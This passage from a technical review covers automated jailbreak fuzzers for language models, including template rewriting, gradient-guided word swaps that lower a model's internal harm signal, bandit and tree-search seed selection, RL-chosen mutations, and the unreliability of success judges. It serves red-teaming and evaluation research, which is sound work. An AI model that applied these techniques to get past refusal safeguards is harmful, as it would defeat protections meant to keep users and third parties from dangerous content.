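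For the lemon question, the rewriting model might write about a greengrocer teaching her nephew to sort fruit. The story fits lemons and bananas but not bricks. To reuse it for a brick, the program might add an opening about the greengrocer building a new wall for her shop. The template still has a placeholder, so PAPILLON can reuse it to some extent. Its results give the number of questions broken, but they don't show how many a single template can break without new sentences.

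Unlike GPTFUZZER's rewriting model, PAPILLON's is given the harmful question and could refuse to help. The model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, evidently complied often enough for the search to work. Gong and colleagues consider this a safety problem in itself, since a model with refusal training will write jailbreak templates as long as they don't look openly malicious.

The PAPILLON paper compares its method with GPTFUZZER using the same questions, a limit of 100 queries per question, and GPT-4 as the final judge. PAPILLON jailbroke a June 2023 version of GPT-4 on 80 per cent of the questions, compared with 22 per cent for GPTFUZZER. The figures were 58 and 38 per cent on Llama-2-7B-Chat, and 90 and 88 per cent on GPT-3.5 Turbo. None of the five methods compared with PAPILLON did better on any of the seven main target models.

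The limit of 100 queries favours PAPILLON somewhat. GPTFUZZER begins with 77 human-written templates, and trying each once would use up most of the limit. It was designed for long searches, with the queries spread over many questions. The comparison is good evidence that fitting templates to questions helps when queries are scarce, but it doesn't show which system would do better with 50,000 queries.

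*Papillon* also reports running the whole search with different rewriting models, a test missing from the work on the five operators. When Gong and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo with Vicuna-7B or Guanaco-7B, two small open models, success on GPT-4 stayed at 80 per cent. On Llama-2-7B-Chat it went from 58 per cent to 58 and 56 per cent. The largest loss was on Gemini Pro, from 82 per cent to 76 and 74 per cent. All the success rates in the paper are even numbers, which suggests a test set of 50 questions, so a loss of eight points would be four questions. At least in this design, a better rewriting model seems to make little difference.

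Template length matters more. PAPILLON normally limits a new template to 200 tokens. When the limit was 50, the success rate fell from 90 to 60 per cent on GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 82 to 46 per cent on Gemini Pro, but hardly changed on two weaker open models. This fits the earlier suggestion that longer templates work better, though the effects of length and content are again hard to separate.

### Choosing words from inside the target model

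*NeuronFuzz* (Xu, Roslan and colleagues, August 2026) replaces words as JBFuzz does, but it uses the target model's internal activity to choose which ones to replace. The researchers wanted a signal that could distinguish between failed templates without waiting for a response.

They first record the activity of units inside the target while it processes thousands of harmful and harmless questions. They keep the units whose activity is reliably higher for harmful questions, checking this on 100 random samples of the data. A simple classifier then turns the activity of these units into an alarm score between 0 and 1:

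S(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · z(x) + b)))

Here *x* is the prompt, z(x) is the activity of the chosen units on a standard scale, and *w* and *b* are values the classifier learns. A high score means that the model's internal activity resembles its usual activity on harmful questions. Some of the training data pairs a harmful question with a harmless one in the same template. Without these pairs, the classifier could learn to detect the style of jailbreak templates instead of harmful content. When Xu and colleagues left out the pairs, success on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 100 to 74 per cent.

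To change a template, the program calculates how strongly the alarm score depends on each token *t*, using the gradient of the score with respect to that token's internal representation e_t:

g_t = ‖∂S / ∂e_t‖

The program masks the three tokens with the largest values, and a small language model suggests words that fit the gaps. The program then tries eight of the resulting variants and favours those with the lowest alarm scores. Each trial only requires the target to process the prompt, which is much quicker than generating an answer.

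The paint-shop template with the lemon question might have an alarm score of 0.95 on the colour-refusing model. If changing "tins" to "jars" lowers the score to 0.80, the program can build on that variant even if the model would still refuse. The score thus guides the search, as code coverage does in AFL.

This only helps if a lower alarm score means that a jailbreak is closer. Xu and colleagues tested 4,000 harmful prompts with templates, sorted them into ten groups by alarm score, and measured how often each group succeeded. On three models, the rank correlation between score and success was between −0.93 and −0.98. The other two models produced too few successes for this analysis.

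A more demanding test used GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025. All versions of the search used the same seeds, word-suggesting model and number of candidates. The search succeeded on 4 per cent of the questions when it chose word positions at random and received only success or failure as feedback. Using the alarm score as feedback, with positions still random, raised this to 21 per cent. Using the gradient to choose the positions raised it to 99 per cent.

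The weakest version of NeuronFuzz is quite similar to JBFuzz, since it changes words at random places and its only feedback is whether a prompt worked. Its seeds were 64 human-written templates, none of which succeeded on GPT-OSS-20B. Random word changes achieved very little without strong seeds, which makes it more likely that JBFuzz owed its success mainly to ChatGPT's new stories. The evidence is indirect, because the targets were different and NeuronFuzz changes only three tokens at a time.

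NeuronFuzz jailbroke five open models on 76 to 100 per cent of 100 questions, searching separately for each question for up to 20 rounds. On Llama 3.1 8B, a successful search took 51 seconds on average and generated one response, to confirm the jailbreak. The conference version of GPTFUZZER took 98 seconds and generated 215. NeuronFuzz generated over 200 fewer responses but only halved the time, because it also has to calculate gradients and score variants. Building the classifier adds about 18 and a half minutes for each new target.

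NeuronFuzz requires the target model's weights, so a customer who can only send prompts to a commercial model cannot run the search on it. It replaces words without adding any, so it cannot produce a new story and still depends on human-written templates for the basic framing.

### Access, cost and reuse

Test conditions can change a success rate more than the choice of design does, so the rates in these papers can't be used to rank the methods. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, JBFuzz's reported rate is 91 per cent, AutoDAN's 61 and PAPILLON's 58. But in Gong and colleagues' experiment, AutoDAN succeeded on only 4 per cent of the questions with that model. Their limit of 100 queries and stricter judge probably explain part of the difference. Liu and colleagues also tested AutoDAN on Llama 2 without a system message, and they note that it does poorly when the model has a robust one. GPTFUZZER's rate on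 the same model is 90 per cent in Gohil's comparison and 38 in Gong and colleagues'.

How well a prompt works on new questions depends partly on whether the search targets one question or many. AutoDAN develops each prompt for one question, and on Llama-2-7B-Chat its success rate fell from 61 to 28 per cent when Liu and colleagues tried the prompts on the next 20 questions in the dataset. NeuronFuzz can also search for one question at a time, but Xu and colleagues ran a second version that scored each template on 100 questions together. The five best templates from that search succeeded on at least 90 per cent of the questions for four models and 82 per cent for the fifth.

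| Design | Access to the target | Cost of one variant | Reusable on other questions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues: five operators | Prompts and responses | One call to a rewriting model, then a full response from the target | Yes, the search looks for templates that work widely |
| Gohil: synonym swaps | Prompts and responses | About 3 milliseconds, then a full response | The templates keep a placeholder, but the paper gives no success rate per template |
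| Liu and colleagues: sentence exchange and word scores | Token probabilities | Almost nothing for an exchange or a call to a language model for a mutation, then scoring by the target | Partly, with a large loss on Llama 2 |
| Gong and colleagues: templates fitted to the question | Prompts and responses | One call to a rewriting model, then a full response | Partly, usually with new sentences for each question |
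| Xu and colleagues: words chosen by internal signals | Weights, internal activity and gradients | One reading of the prompt and a share of the gradient calculation, with a full response only at the end | Yes, if the search scores templates on many questions together |

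## Choosing which template to rewrite next

A fuzzer has to choose a seed template before it writes each variant, and its budget limits how many times it can choose. In a search on 100 questions, Yu and colleagues can test about 500 new templates, and the pool starts with 77 human-written ones. If the program divided its rounds evenly, each original would get six or seven rewrites, and fewer as successful variants joined the pool.

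Some seeds never lead to anything useful, so it makes sense to return to those that have worked, which researchers call exploitation. But after one or two attempts, a good seed is hard to tell from a lucky one, and a seed that starts poorly might still turn out better than the current best. The program therefore also needs exploration, which means using some rounds to test seeds it has rarely tried.

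### Random choice, round robin and the upper confidence bound

Random choice gives every template in the pool the same chance. Round robin goes through the pool in order and then starts again, an approach Yu and colleagues took from AFL. Under both rules, a template's past results affect selection only indirectly, because its successful variants join the pool and later rounds are then more likely to pick the template or one of its variants.

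The upper confidence bound (UCB) uses the results directly. It gives each seed a score, and the program picks the seed with the highest:

score = r̄ + c · √(2 ln N / (n + 1))

Here r̄ is the average reward of the variants made from the seed, *N* is the number of rounds so far, *n* is the number of times the program has picked this seed, and *c* is a constant. In a search on many questions, the reward is the share of questions for which a variant jailbreaks the model. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty that shrinks when the program picks the seed and grows slowly while it picks others, so the program eventually returns to a neglected seed.

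Suppose the search on the colour-refusing model has run for 12 rounds with three seeds, leaving aside any new templates. Seed A, the pub quiz, has an average reward of 0.6 after nine uses. Seed B, the paint shop, has 0.3 after two. The painter's memoir, seed C, failed on its only use. At *c* = 0.5, the scores of A and B are

A: 0.6 + 0.5 · √(2 ln 12 / 10) = 0.952

B: 0.3 + 0.5 · √(2 ln 12 / 3) = 0.944

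| Seed | Average reward | Uses | Score at c = 0.5 | Score at c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, pub quiz | 0.6 | 9 | 0.952 | 1.305 |
| B, paint shop | 0.3 | 2 | 0.944 | 1.587 |
| C, memoir | 0 | 1 | 0.788 | 1.576 |

A wins narrowly at *c* = 0.5 and B wins at *c* = 1, with the switch at about *c* = 0.515. Even at *c* = 0.5, if A's next variant also earns 0.6, A's score falls to 0.941 while B's rises to 0.954, so B gets the following turn.

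UCB is a standard method for the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines by playing them. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) applies this problem to an attacker choosing from a list of known jailbreaks. It measures regret, the gap between the attacker's success rate and that of the single best jailbreak in hindsight. Bandit theory implies that a suitable rule can bring this gap close to zero over enough rounds.

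That result doesn't fully apply to fuzzing, because the theory assumes a fixed list and a fuzzer's pool keeps growing. The goal in fuzzing is also to find a seed that will produce one excellent variant, which may not be the seed with the best average.

Yu and colleagues worry that UCB can fix on one family of templates. If a seed succeeds early, the program may keep returning to it and leave better seeds unexplored. The growth of the pool could make this worse. In the example, an unused template would score 1.115 at *c* = 0.5, counting its missing average as zero, which would place it ahead of all three older seeds. A productive seed keeps adding new templates like this, so its descendants can take up much of the budget.

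### The tree of descendants

Yu and colleagues' alternative, MCTS-Explore, is a version of Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a branching set of choices and concentrates on branches with good results. The program arranges the templates in a family tree. The root is an empty starting point, the human-written templates are its children, and each successful variant becomes a child of the seed it came from. A crossover variant has two parents, so the program places it under the one that the selection rule picked.

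To choose a seed, the program starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the child with the highest score until it reaches a leaf, which is a template without children. The score has the same form as before, except that *N* is now the number of visits to the parent. The conference paper by Yu and colleagues omits the +1 and also *c*, which amounts to setting *c* to 1. After testing the new variant, the program updates the average reward and the visit count of every template along the path.

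A family of fifty templates has fifty entries in a flat pool but only one at the top of the tree, the original template. That original must have a higher average than the other originals before any of its descendants can be selected.

Yu and colleagues say plain tree search has two weaknesses. Once the paint-shop template has a child, the program can never rewrite that template again, because it always continues down to a leaf. The search can also keep following one successful branch deeper. MCTS-Explore makes one change to address each weakness.

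The first change lets the program stop early. After each step down the tree, it stops with probability *p* and uses the template it has reached. Yu and colleagues set *p* to 0.1. If the favoured path leads through four inner templates to a leaf, the program reaches the leaf with probability

0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66

and rewrites one of the inner templates the other 34 per cent of the time. Since it still follows the highest scores down, early stopping gives older members of a favoured family another chance but does nothing for families with low scores.

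The second change reduces the reward for long paths. If a variant earns a reward *r* above zero, the program replaces it with

max(r − αL, β)

where *L* is the length of the path, counting the root, α is the penalty per step and β is the least that a success can earn. The defaults are α = 0.1 and β = 0.2. Suppose the path runs from the root through the paint shop and its child to its grandchild, so that *L* = 4, and the new variant breaks half the questions. The reduced reward would be 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, which is below the minimum, so the program records 0.2. The same success from an original template, where *L* = 2, would earn 0.3.

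Because of the minimum, the published formula gives good variants a higher reward than barely successful ones only near the top of the tree. At path length 4, any variant that breaks between one question and 60 per cent of the questions earns 0.2. From length 8 onwards, even a variant that breaks every question earns only 0.2.

This loss of detail may not matter much. Yu and colleagues varied each setting on Llama-2-7B-Chat and reported fairly stable performance for α between 0.1 and 0.5, β between 0 and 0.5, and *p* between 0.1 and 0.3. At α = 0.5, the reward for every success is exactly β, because even the shortest path has a penalty of 1. If the search performs about as well at that setting, it mainly depends on whether a variant succeeded at all.

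*TRAP* (2026) uses a tree of attack strategies instead of finished templates, and its program learns a set of preferences at each branching point. The program gives the last choice on the path the full reward and changes its preferences less at branching points nearer the root. MCTS-Explore gives every template on the path the same reduced reward, although the original template at the top may have had little to do with a distant descendant's success.

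### How much the selection rule matters

Yu and colleagues compared the rules on Llama-2-7B-Chat in both papers, with 50,000 queries per search and all five operators. The 2024 figures are averages of five runs on the harder question set. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Selection rule | Top-1 (2023) | Top-5 (2023) | Top-1 (2024) | Top-5 (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 37 | 55 | 34.32 | 55.52 |
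| Round robin | 29 | 59 | 29.15 | 56.59 |
| Plain tree search | – | – | 50.18 | 78.38 |
| Upper confidence bound | 55 | 81 | 53.84 | 81.73 |
| MCTS-Explore | 60 | 87 | 57.82 | 85.02 |

Using past rewards helps. In 2024, UCB beat random choice by 19.5 points on top-1 success, far more than run-to-run variation could plausibly explain. The 2023 gap was similar. The selection rule also mattered more than any single operator. Replacing MCTS-Explore with random choice lowered performance by 23.5 points, while removing the most useful operator lowered it by 6.4.

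The evidence for choosing MCTS-Explore over UCB is weaker. In 2024 it led by 3.98 points on top-1 success. The paper doesn't report the spread for UCB. If UCB's results varied between runs as much as MCTS-Explore's, with a standard deviation of 2.99 points, that lead is 2.1 standard errors, which puts it just below the 4.4-point threshold used to compare operators. On top-5 success the lead is 3.29 points, or about 1.5 standard errors. MCTS-Explore also led in 2023, so a small advantage is plausible, but neither experiment establishes it.

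Its two changes seem to improve on plain tree search, with a gain of 7.64 points on top-1 success, about four standard errors. But plain tree search did no better than UCB, which has no tree, so the changes may mostly fix problems that the tree introduced.

Yu and colleagues attribute the advantage to diversity. Their drawings of the search trees show that UCB concentrates on a few families, while MCTS-Explore selects from more of them but still selects the productive ones more often. If diversity were the main benefit, one might expect a larger lead on top-5 success, which benefits from templates that break different questions. The lead on that measure was slightly larger in 2023 but slightly smaller in 2024.

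Other fuzzers have adopted MCTS-Explore for different purposes. *ORFuzz* (2025), which tests whether models refuse harmless requests, uses a variant in which the first layer of the tree holds categories of request. This directs the search towards categories the model refuses more often. Shen and colleagues use an adaptive version to pick chat templates. They also choose which change to apply to a template. The probability of choosing each change is proportional to its past performance plus a bonus for rarely used changes, and this bonus shrinks as the search goes on.

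### Learned values in TurboFuzzLLM

Goel and colleagues' system, TurboFuzzLLM, learns which template to rewrite and which operator to use. For templates, it treats the pool as a bandit problem and keeps one value *Q* per template. After testing a variant of template *t*, it updates the value:

Q(t) ← (1 − η) · Q(t) + η · (r + γ · max Q)

Here *r* is the variant's success rate, η is the learning rate, and max *Q* is the highest value in the pool. The defaults are η = 0.3 and γ = 0.02. Suppose the paint shop has a value of 0.2, the best template has 0.5, and a new paint-shop variant breaks three of ten questions. The new value is

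0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.02 × 0.5) = 0.233

The last term adds only 0.003, so the value is close to a running average that gives recent results the most weight, whereas UCB weights a seed's first result as heavily as its latest. Giving older results less weight probably suits TurboFuzzLLM, which drops each question as soon as a template succeeds on it. The remaining questions get harder, so early successes overstate what a seed can still achieve.

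The program picks at random from the whole pool with probability ε and otherwise picks templates in proportion to their values. In the second case, a template with a value of 0.4 is twice as likely to be picked as one with 0.2. At the start, ε is 1, so every choice is random. ε then shrinks by 3 per cent at a time to a minimum of 0.2, which would take about 53 rounds if it shrinks once per round.

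The running operator scores described earlier come from Q-learning, which learns the value of each action in each situation. Here the situation is the template's family, so the paint shop template and all its descendants share one row in a table of values, with one column per operator. The table can record, for example, that expanding works well for the paint shop family and crossover for the pub quiz family. But it cannot record that shortening helps only after an expansion, because a template's row is the same however much it has been rewritten.

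Learning also requires enough rounds. With 200 questions and a budget of 4,000 queries, testing every variant on every question would allow only about 20 variants unless the list of questions shrank quickly. TurboFuzzLLM therefore abandons a variant if it produces no jailbreak on a tenth of the questions, 20 in this case. It also tries the original templates unchanged before the search starts, which gives the tables their first values.

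Goel and colleagues replaced each learned choice separately, then both together, testing on GPT-4o with the same 200 questions. The table gives the percentage of questions broken.

| | Learned choice of operator | Random choice of operator |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit over templates | 98 | 75 |
| Tree search over templates | 72 | 76 |

Together, the two learned parts added 22 points, and removing either one lost more than 20, because neither helped without the other. With random operators, the bandit did no better than tree search, and with tree search, learned operators did no better than random ones. The two parts may depend on each other, since good operator choices are of little use on poor templates, and good templates are of little use with poor operator choices. The full system may also have had a lucky run.

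Goel and colleagues rank the selection rules below their other improvements. Success fell to 31 per cent when the system could not abandon failing variants. Part of that drop may have occurred because the search tested fewer variants, which gave the selection rules fewer results to learn from.

### RLbreaker's trained agent

Chen and colleagues' system, RLbreaker, uses reinforcement learning to train a network, called the agent, to choose among the five operators, but not to choose which template to rewrite. A text encoder, a model that gives similar texts similar numbers, turns the current prompt into a list of numbers. The agent takes this list and produces a probability for each operator. Because it works from the prompt's text, it could in principle learn that a long template needs shortening, regardless of which earlier templates it came from.

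In training, the agent starts with one template and one question and applies up to five operators in a row. After each one, the program compares the target's response with a reference answer from a model without refusal training. The reward is the cosine similarity of the two encoded texts:

r = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here *u* and *v* are the encoded response and reference answer. For the lemon question, a reply about citrus fruit would probably score higher than a refusal, and "yellow" higher still. Unlike GPTFUZZER, the agent can therefore learn from responses that are close to the reference answer. Training on a question stops when the reward passes a threshold, 0.7 by default, or after the fifth operator.

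The agent also gives an operator credit for what happens later. It learns from the return, which adds up the rewards that follow a choice and gives less weight to distant ones:

R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Suppose an expansion earns a reward of 0.55 because the target still declines, but shortening the result then earns 0.8. With γ = 0.9, the expansion's return is 0.55 + 0.72 = 1.27. The training method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes operators with high returns more likely but limits how much any one update can change their probabilities. PPO normally uses a second network to estimate the expected return, then subtracts that estimate from the actual return. Chen and colleagues left out the second network because a poor estimate could mislead the agent. On Vicuna-7B, rewards during training were higher and steadier without this network.

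For a new question, RLbreaker takes a template produced in training and lets the agent change it up to five times. If GPT-4 judges that every attempt failed, RLbreaker tries another template, up to a maximum of 200 to 1,000 depending on the target. Chen and colleagues also state a limit of 10,000 queries for training and testing together, which is hard to reconcile with these maximums. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the maximum is 500 templates. With five changes to each and a query after every change, a failed question would take 2,500 queries, so four failed questions would use up the whole limit, unless training produced far fewer than 500 templates.

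RLbreaker jailbroke Llama-2-7B-Chat on 74 per cent of the test questions, compared with 45 per cent for GPTFUZZER. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rates were 37 and 10 per cent. GPTFUZZER used a weaker rewriting model in this comparison, but RLbreaker did about as well when Chen and colleagues gave it that model. The systems still differ in their rewards, their use of training templates and the number of templates they try on each question, so the gap doesn't measure how much the agent alone contributes.

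The reward is also only a rough guide to success. On Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, GPTFUZZER's responses had an average similarity to the reference answers of 0.79, compared with 0.75 for RLbreaker's. Yet GPT-4 judged that GPTFUZZER had jailbroken the model on 57 per cent of the questions and RLbreaker on all of them. Chen and colleagues explain that a response can answer the question without resembling the reference.

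They support guided search with a calculation about finding one square on a grid of *n* × *n* squares. A systematic sweep needs at most *n*² visits, while random guessing needs about 3*n*² to find the square with 95 per cent probability. But a sweep follows a fixed order whatever the earlier visits reveal, so it resembles round robin more than a trained agent. Round robin did no better than random choice in Yu and colleagues' experiments.

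The most direct evidence for the agent is that success fell noticeably on Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo when a random agent or Vicuna-13B, a general language model, chose the operators instead. Chen and colleagues show these results only in a chart and report no repeat runs. They also applied both replacements directly to the test questions without a training phase. RLbreaker starts its tests from templates it improved in training, so if the replacements started from the original ones, weaker starting templates explain part of the drop. Starting a random agent from RLbreaker's improved templates would show how much the learned choice of operator adds.

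## Deciding and counting what is a success

Every selection rule, and every success rate reported so far, relies on a record of which variants worked. A search that sends 50,000 prompts produces too many responses for people to read, so a program has to decide which ones are jailbreaks. The program's mistakes distort the final score and can steer the search towards templates that don't work.

### Four kinds of response

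Yu and colleagues divide responses into four classes. The colour-refusing model could produce any of them when the paint-shop template asks about a lemon:

- Full refusal: "I'm sorry, but I can't name colours."
- Partial refusal, in which the model joins in the story but withholds the answer: "Happy to help the shop! I can't give you a colour, but I can suggest a font for the label."
- Partial compliance, in which it answers and adds a warning: "Yellow, although I really shouldn't be naming colours."
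- Full compliance: "Yellow."

Only partial and full compliance count as jailbreaks. A warning in the response makes no difference, because the response still contains content the model was supposed to withhold. Some templates ask for two answers side by side, one normal and one unrestricted. If the normal answer is a refusal and the other is "yellow", the response counts as a jailbreak.

The classes depend on whether the model gives an answer, even a wrong one, so "Purple" would count as full compliance. The classes also fit OpenAI's safe-completions poorly, because a labeller has to decide whether a deliberately general answer gives too much information.

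### A judge trained on ChatGPT's responses

GPTFUZZER's judge is RoBERTa-large, a small language model that Yu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned to label each response as a jailbreak or not. To get training data, they sent ChatGPT all 7,700 combinations of the 77 human-written templates and 100 questions. Four researchers labelled the responses by hand in about three days and voted on the unclear cases.

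The researchers trained the judge on the responses to 80 of the questions and validated it on the 1,540 responses to the other 20. They also tested four alternative methods on the same 1,540. In the table, the true-positive rate is the share of real jailbreaks that a method recognises, and the false-positive rate is the share of other responses that it wrongly labels as jailbreaks.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | True-positive rate (%) | False-positive rate (%) | Time |
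|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 71.03 | 34.31 | 8.84 | Under 1 second |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 67.59 | 12.66 | 3.31 | 4 min 21 s |
| ChatGPT | 87.79 | 87.78 | 12.26 | 9 min 15 s |
| GPT-4 | 92.01 | 92.47 | 8.24 | 1 h 27 min |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 96.16 | 94.12 | 2.71 | 37 s |

These rates imply that about 35 per cent of the validation responses were real jailbreaks. A method that never reported a jailbreak would have been right about 65 per cent of the time, and the moderation service did little better. Yu and colleagues suggest that the service missed so many jailbreaks because a calmly worded list of steps towards a crime may contain no toxic words.

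Keyword matching counts a response as a jailbreak if it contains no phrase from a list of typical refusal phrases. The list in this test included "illegal", "unethical" and even "Hello", which can easily occur in a response that complies but adds a warning. This probably explains why the method missed two thirds of the jailbreaks.

RoBERTa was the most accurate judge and was much faster than GPT-4. It had an advantage because it was trained on labels from the same four people whose labels served as the correct answers, while GPT-4 had only written instructions. The validation set also contained the same 77 templates as the training set, so it tested the judge on new questions but not on new templates, which are mostly what a search produces.

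### Why rare successes are often false

An accurate judge can still be wrong about most of the successes it records. If *π* is the share of responses that are real jailbreaks, *t* the true-positive rate and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of recorded successes that are real is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

This share is called the judge's precision. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 responses are real jailbreaks, so *π* is 1 per cent. At the validation test's error rates, the judge correctly labels 94 of these and mislabels 2.71 per cent of the other 9,900, which adds 268 false successes. Only 26 per cent of the 362 recorded successes are real. With the same error rates, precision would be 79 per cent if a tenth of the responses were jailbreaks, and 95 per cent if 35 per cent were, as in the validation set.

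Real jailbreaks are rarest at the start of a search on a well-defended model, which is when the program decides what to build on. In the experiments with 100 questions, Yu and colleagues' program adds a template to the pool if it succeeds on at least one of them. If the judge's errors were independent, a template that never worked would get in with probability

1 − 0.9729^100 ≈ 0.94

MCTS-Explore would then give the branch its minimum reward of 0.2 for that one error. Variants of the template would probably draw similar responses and cause similar errors, so one false success can lead to many more. Yu and colleagues acknowledge in the 2024 paper that misclassified responses could misguide the search.

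These calculations assume that the judge's error rates are the same on other targets, but Yu and colleagues' results suggest that they aren't. When they tried the 77 human-written templates on Llama-2-7B-Chat for the preprint, an average of 0.96 templates succeeded per question, or 96 successes in 7,700 responses (1.25 per cent). Assuming that the RoBERTa judge counted them, its false-positive rate on this model was below 1.3 per cent even if every success was an error. Llama 2's refusals may have been easier to recognise than ChatGPT's. But even a false-positive rate of 0.5 per cent would account for about 38 of the 96 successes.

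The judge could do worse on other targets than in validation, because all its training responses came from ChatGPT. It also takes in at most 512 tokens, roughly 400 words, so it could miss an answer that comes after a long story. Neither paper reports the judge's error rates on any target except ChatGPT.

### Scoring the content of a response

Later judges try to measure how much of the withheld content a response contains. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) found that earlier automated judges greatly overstated the success of jailbreaks compared with human judgments. It introduced a benchmark, StrongREJECT, whose judge asks whether the response is a refusal, how specific it is and how convincing it is. With *r* = 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and with specificity *s* and convincingness *c* on scales from 1 to 5, the score is

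z = (1 − r)(s + c − 2) / 8

"Yellow" would get 5 on both scales and a score of 1. "The sort of shade that cheers up a kitchen" might get 2 for specificity and 4 for convincingness, for a score of 0.5. Many studies count only scores above 0.5 as jailbreaks, so they would not count this response.

The choice of judge can reverse a ranking of attacks. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks on three small open models, using 50 harmful requests and three judges. One attack translated the requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Keyword matching counted it as successful in 96.0 per cent of cases, a fine-tuned classifier in 62.7 per cent, and a Qwen3 model using the StrongREJECT criteria in 2.7 per cent. The attack ranked first of the eight with the first two judges and last with the third.

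Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final responses that the classifier had selected for one of the models. In 31 of them, the model had only translated the request back into English. A fuzzer could produce the same kind of false success, for example when crossover turns the question into a text to translate.

The fine-tuned classifier was not consistently stricter or more lenient than the StrongREJECT-style judge. For an attack that uses nested fictional scenes, the classifier recorded no successes, while the StrongREJECT-style judge recorded a success rate of 37.3 per cent. Across all eight attacks, the average success rate was 68.3 per cent with keyword matching, 20.0 per cent with the classifier and 26.8 per cent with the StrongREJECT-style judge. The study had no independent human labels for the individual responses, so it does not establish which judge is most accurate.

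### Checking judges against people

*Know Thy Judge* (2025) tested four open-source safety judges on 300 labelled examples, changing the style of the text and altering outputs to mislead the judges. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) came closer to a real search by using responses from five kinds of attack on four open models. The researchers kept only the responses that a StrongREJECT judge scored as harmful. People then rated 6,642 of these from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. This threshold is close to Yu and colleagues' line between partial refusal and partial compliance.

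The human raters found only 1,437 of the 6,642 responses harmful, or 22 per cent. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless.) The StrongREJECT judge's precision was therefore about as low as in the calculation with 1 per cent real jailbreaks. The 22 per cent is not an estimate for attacks in general, because the researchers chose how many responses to label from each attack and model.

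They then compared four other judges with the human labels on a set balanced between harmful and harmless responses, and found them only slightly better than chance on average. This test was far harder than the one on which RoBERTa scored 96.16 per cent, because it left out every response that the StrongREJECT judge had recognised as harmless, including most plain refusals. A judge that agreed with StrongREJECT on every response would have scored 50 per cent. The low accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how judges handle ordinary responses, but it shows that a second judge often fails to catch the first one's false positives.

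*A Coin Flip for Safety* also describes two ways an attack can unintentionally exploit a judge's errors. An attack that samples up to 10,000 responses per question has many chances to hit a false positive. An attack that uses the judge's verdicts to improve its prompts may end up producing text that the judge mislabels. A template fuzzer does both, although the study didn't include one.

To correct a success rate, the researchers multiply it by the judge's precision. A recorded rate of 80 per cent at 50 per cent precision becomes 40 per cent. This can lower the rate too much when a question has several recorded successes. If five responses each had an independent 50 per cent chance of being a real success, the chance that at least one was real would be 97 per cent. The researchers also recommend collecting several recorded successes per question to make the verdict on it more reliable.

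Other checks have gone better. In *Break Me If You Can* (2026), three language models voted on each response, and human annotators confirmed 94.2 per cent of the successes. Voting may cancel out some errors, but the confirmation rate also depends on how often the attack works. If 80 per cent of the responses were real jailbreaks, a judge with the error rates ChatGPT had in Yu and colleagues' test would have a precision of 97 per cent. A high confirmation rate for a strong attack therefore doesn't show that the same judge would be reliable for a weak one.

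*ATTCK-R* (2026), a system for attacks that extend over a conversation, tested three possible judges on 279 conversations labelled by two cybersecurity PhD students. GPT-OSS-20B had an F1 score of 86 per cent, GPT-4o-mini 66 and Qwen3-8B 62. The F1 score is high only when precision and the true-positive rate are both high. The judge's verdicts also guide the attack as it runs, so a poor judge would have affected both the search and the reported result.

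Better instructions may not fix a poor judge. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language-model judges and found that they rarely changed their verdicts when given a definition of safety that conflicted with the one they had learned. A researcher who gives a general-purpose model the four classes above should therefore check that it applies them.

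### Success per template and per question

Once the judge has labelled the responses, a template's attack success rate can be calculated as the share of questions on which it works. Yu and colleagues report this rate for the best template (top-1) and for the best five together (top-5). They also count the questions on which at least one template in a whole set works, a number that cannot fall as the set grows.

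Top-5 success can be high even when every template is mediocre. Five templates that each work on 40 per cent of the questions, independently of one another, would together reach

1 − (1 − 0.4)^5 ≈ 0.92

Judge errors accumulate in the same way. At the false-positive rate measured on the validation set, five templates that never worked would together still score about 13 per cent.

Real templates together usually succeed on fewer questions than the formula predicts, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose the colour-refusing model can easily be made to reveal half the colours but never reveals the rest. Five templates that each work on 80 per cent of the easy half also average 40 per cent overall, but together they reach only 50 per cent. Templates from the same family are also likely to fail on the same questions.

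Yu and colleagues' 2023 results for Llama-2-7B-Chat show the gap. The last column gives the top-5 success that five independent templates would have if each were as good as the best one.

| Templates | Top-1 (%) | Top-5 (%) | Five independent copies of the best (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 20 | 47 | 67 |
| Search with random seed selection | 37 | 55 | 90 |
| Full GPTFUZZER search | 60 | 87 | 99 |

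The gap is partly because the other four templates are weaker than the best. But in the search with random selection, this could explain the whole gap only if those four averaged about 8 per cent, compared with 37 for the best. That seems unlikely with about 500 new templates to choose from, so the five probably failed on many of the same questions.

### Success after many attempts

A similar effect occurs when a program keeps trying the same question. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the probability of at least one success in *K* attempts is

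1 − (1 − p)^K

At *p* = 0.01, the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts is 99 per cent. In one of their experiments, Yu and colleagues allow up to 500 queries for each question and stop at the first success. The formula also applies to false positives. With a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, a search allowed 500 queries per question would record success on 39 per cent of the questions even if it never produced a real jailbreak.

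Nguyen and colleagues showed that sampling more responses can raise the measured success rate without any jailbreak. They sent Llama-2-7B-Chat their 50 requests in the original wording. With one response per request, all three judges recorded no successes. With 100 responses per request at a temperature of 0.8, keyword matching recorded success on every request, the fine-tuned classifier on 80 per cent and the StrongREJECT-style judge on 50 per cent. One author's informal reading put the figure at about 42 per cent. Some of the other responses were incoherent text containing words related to the request.

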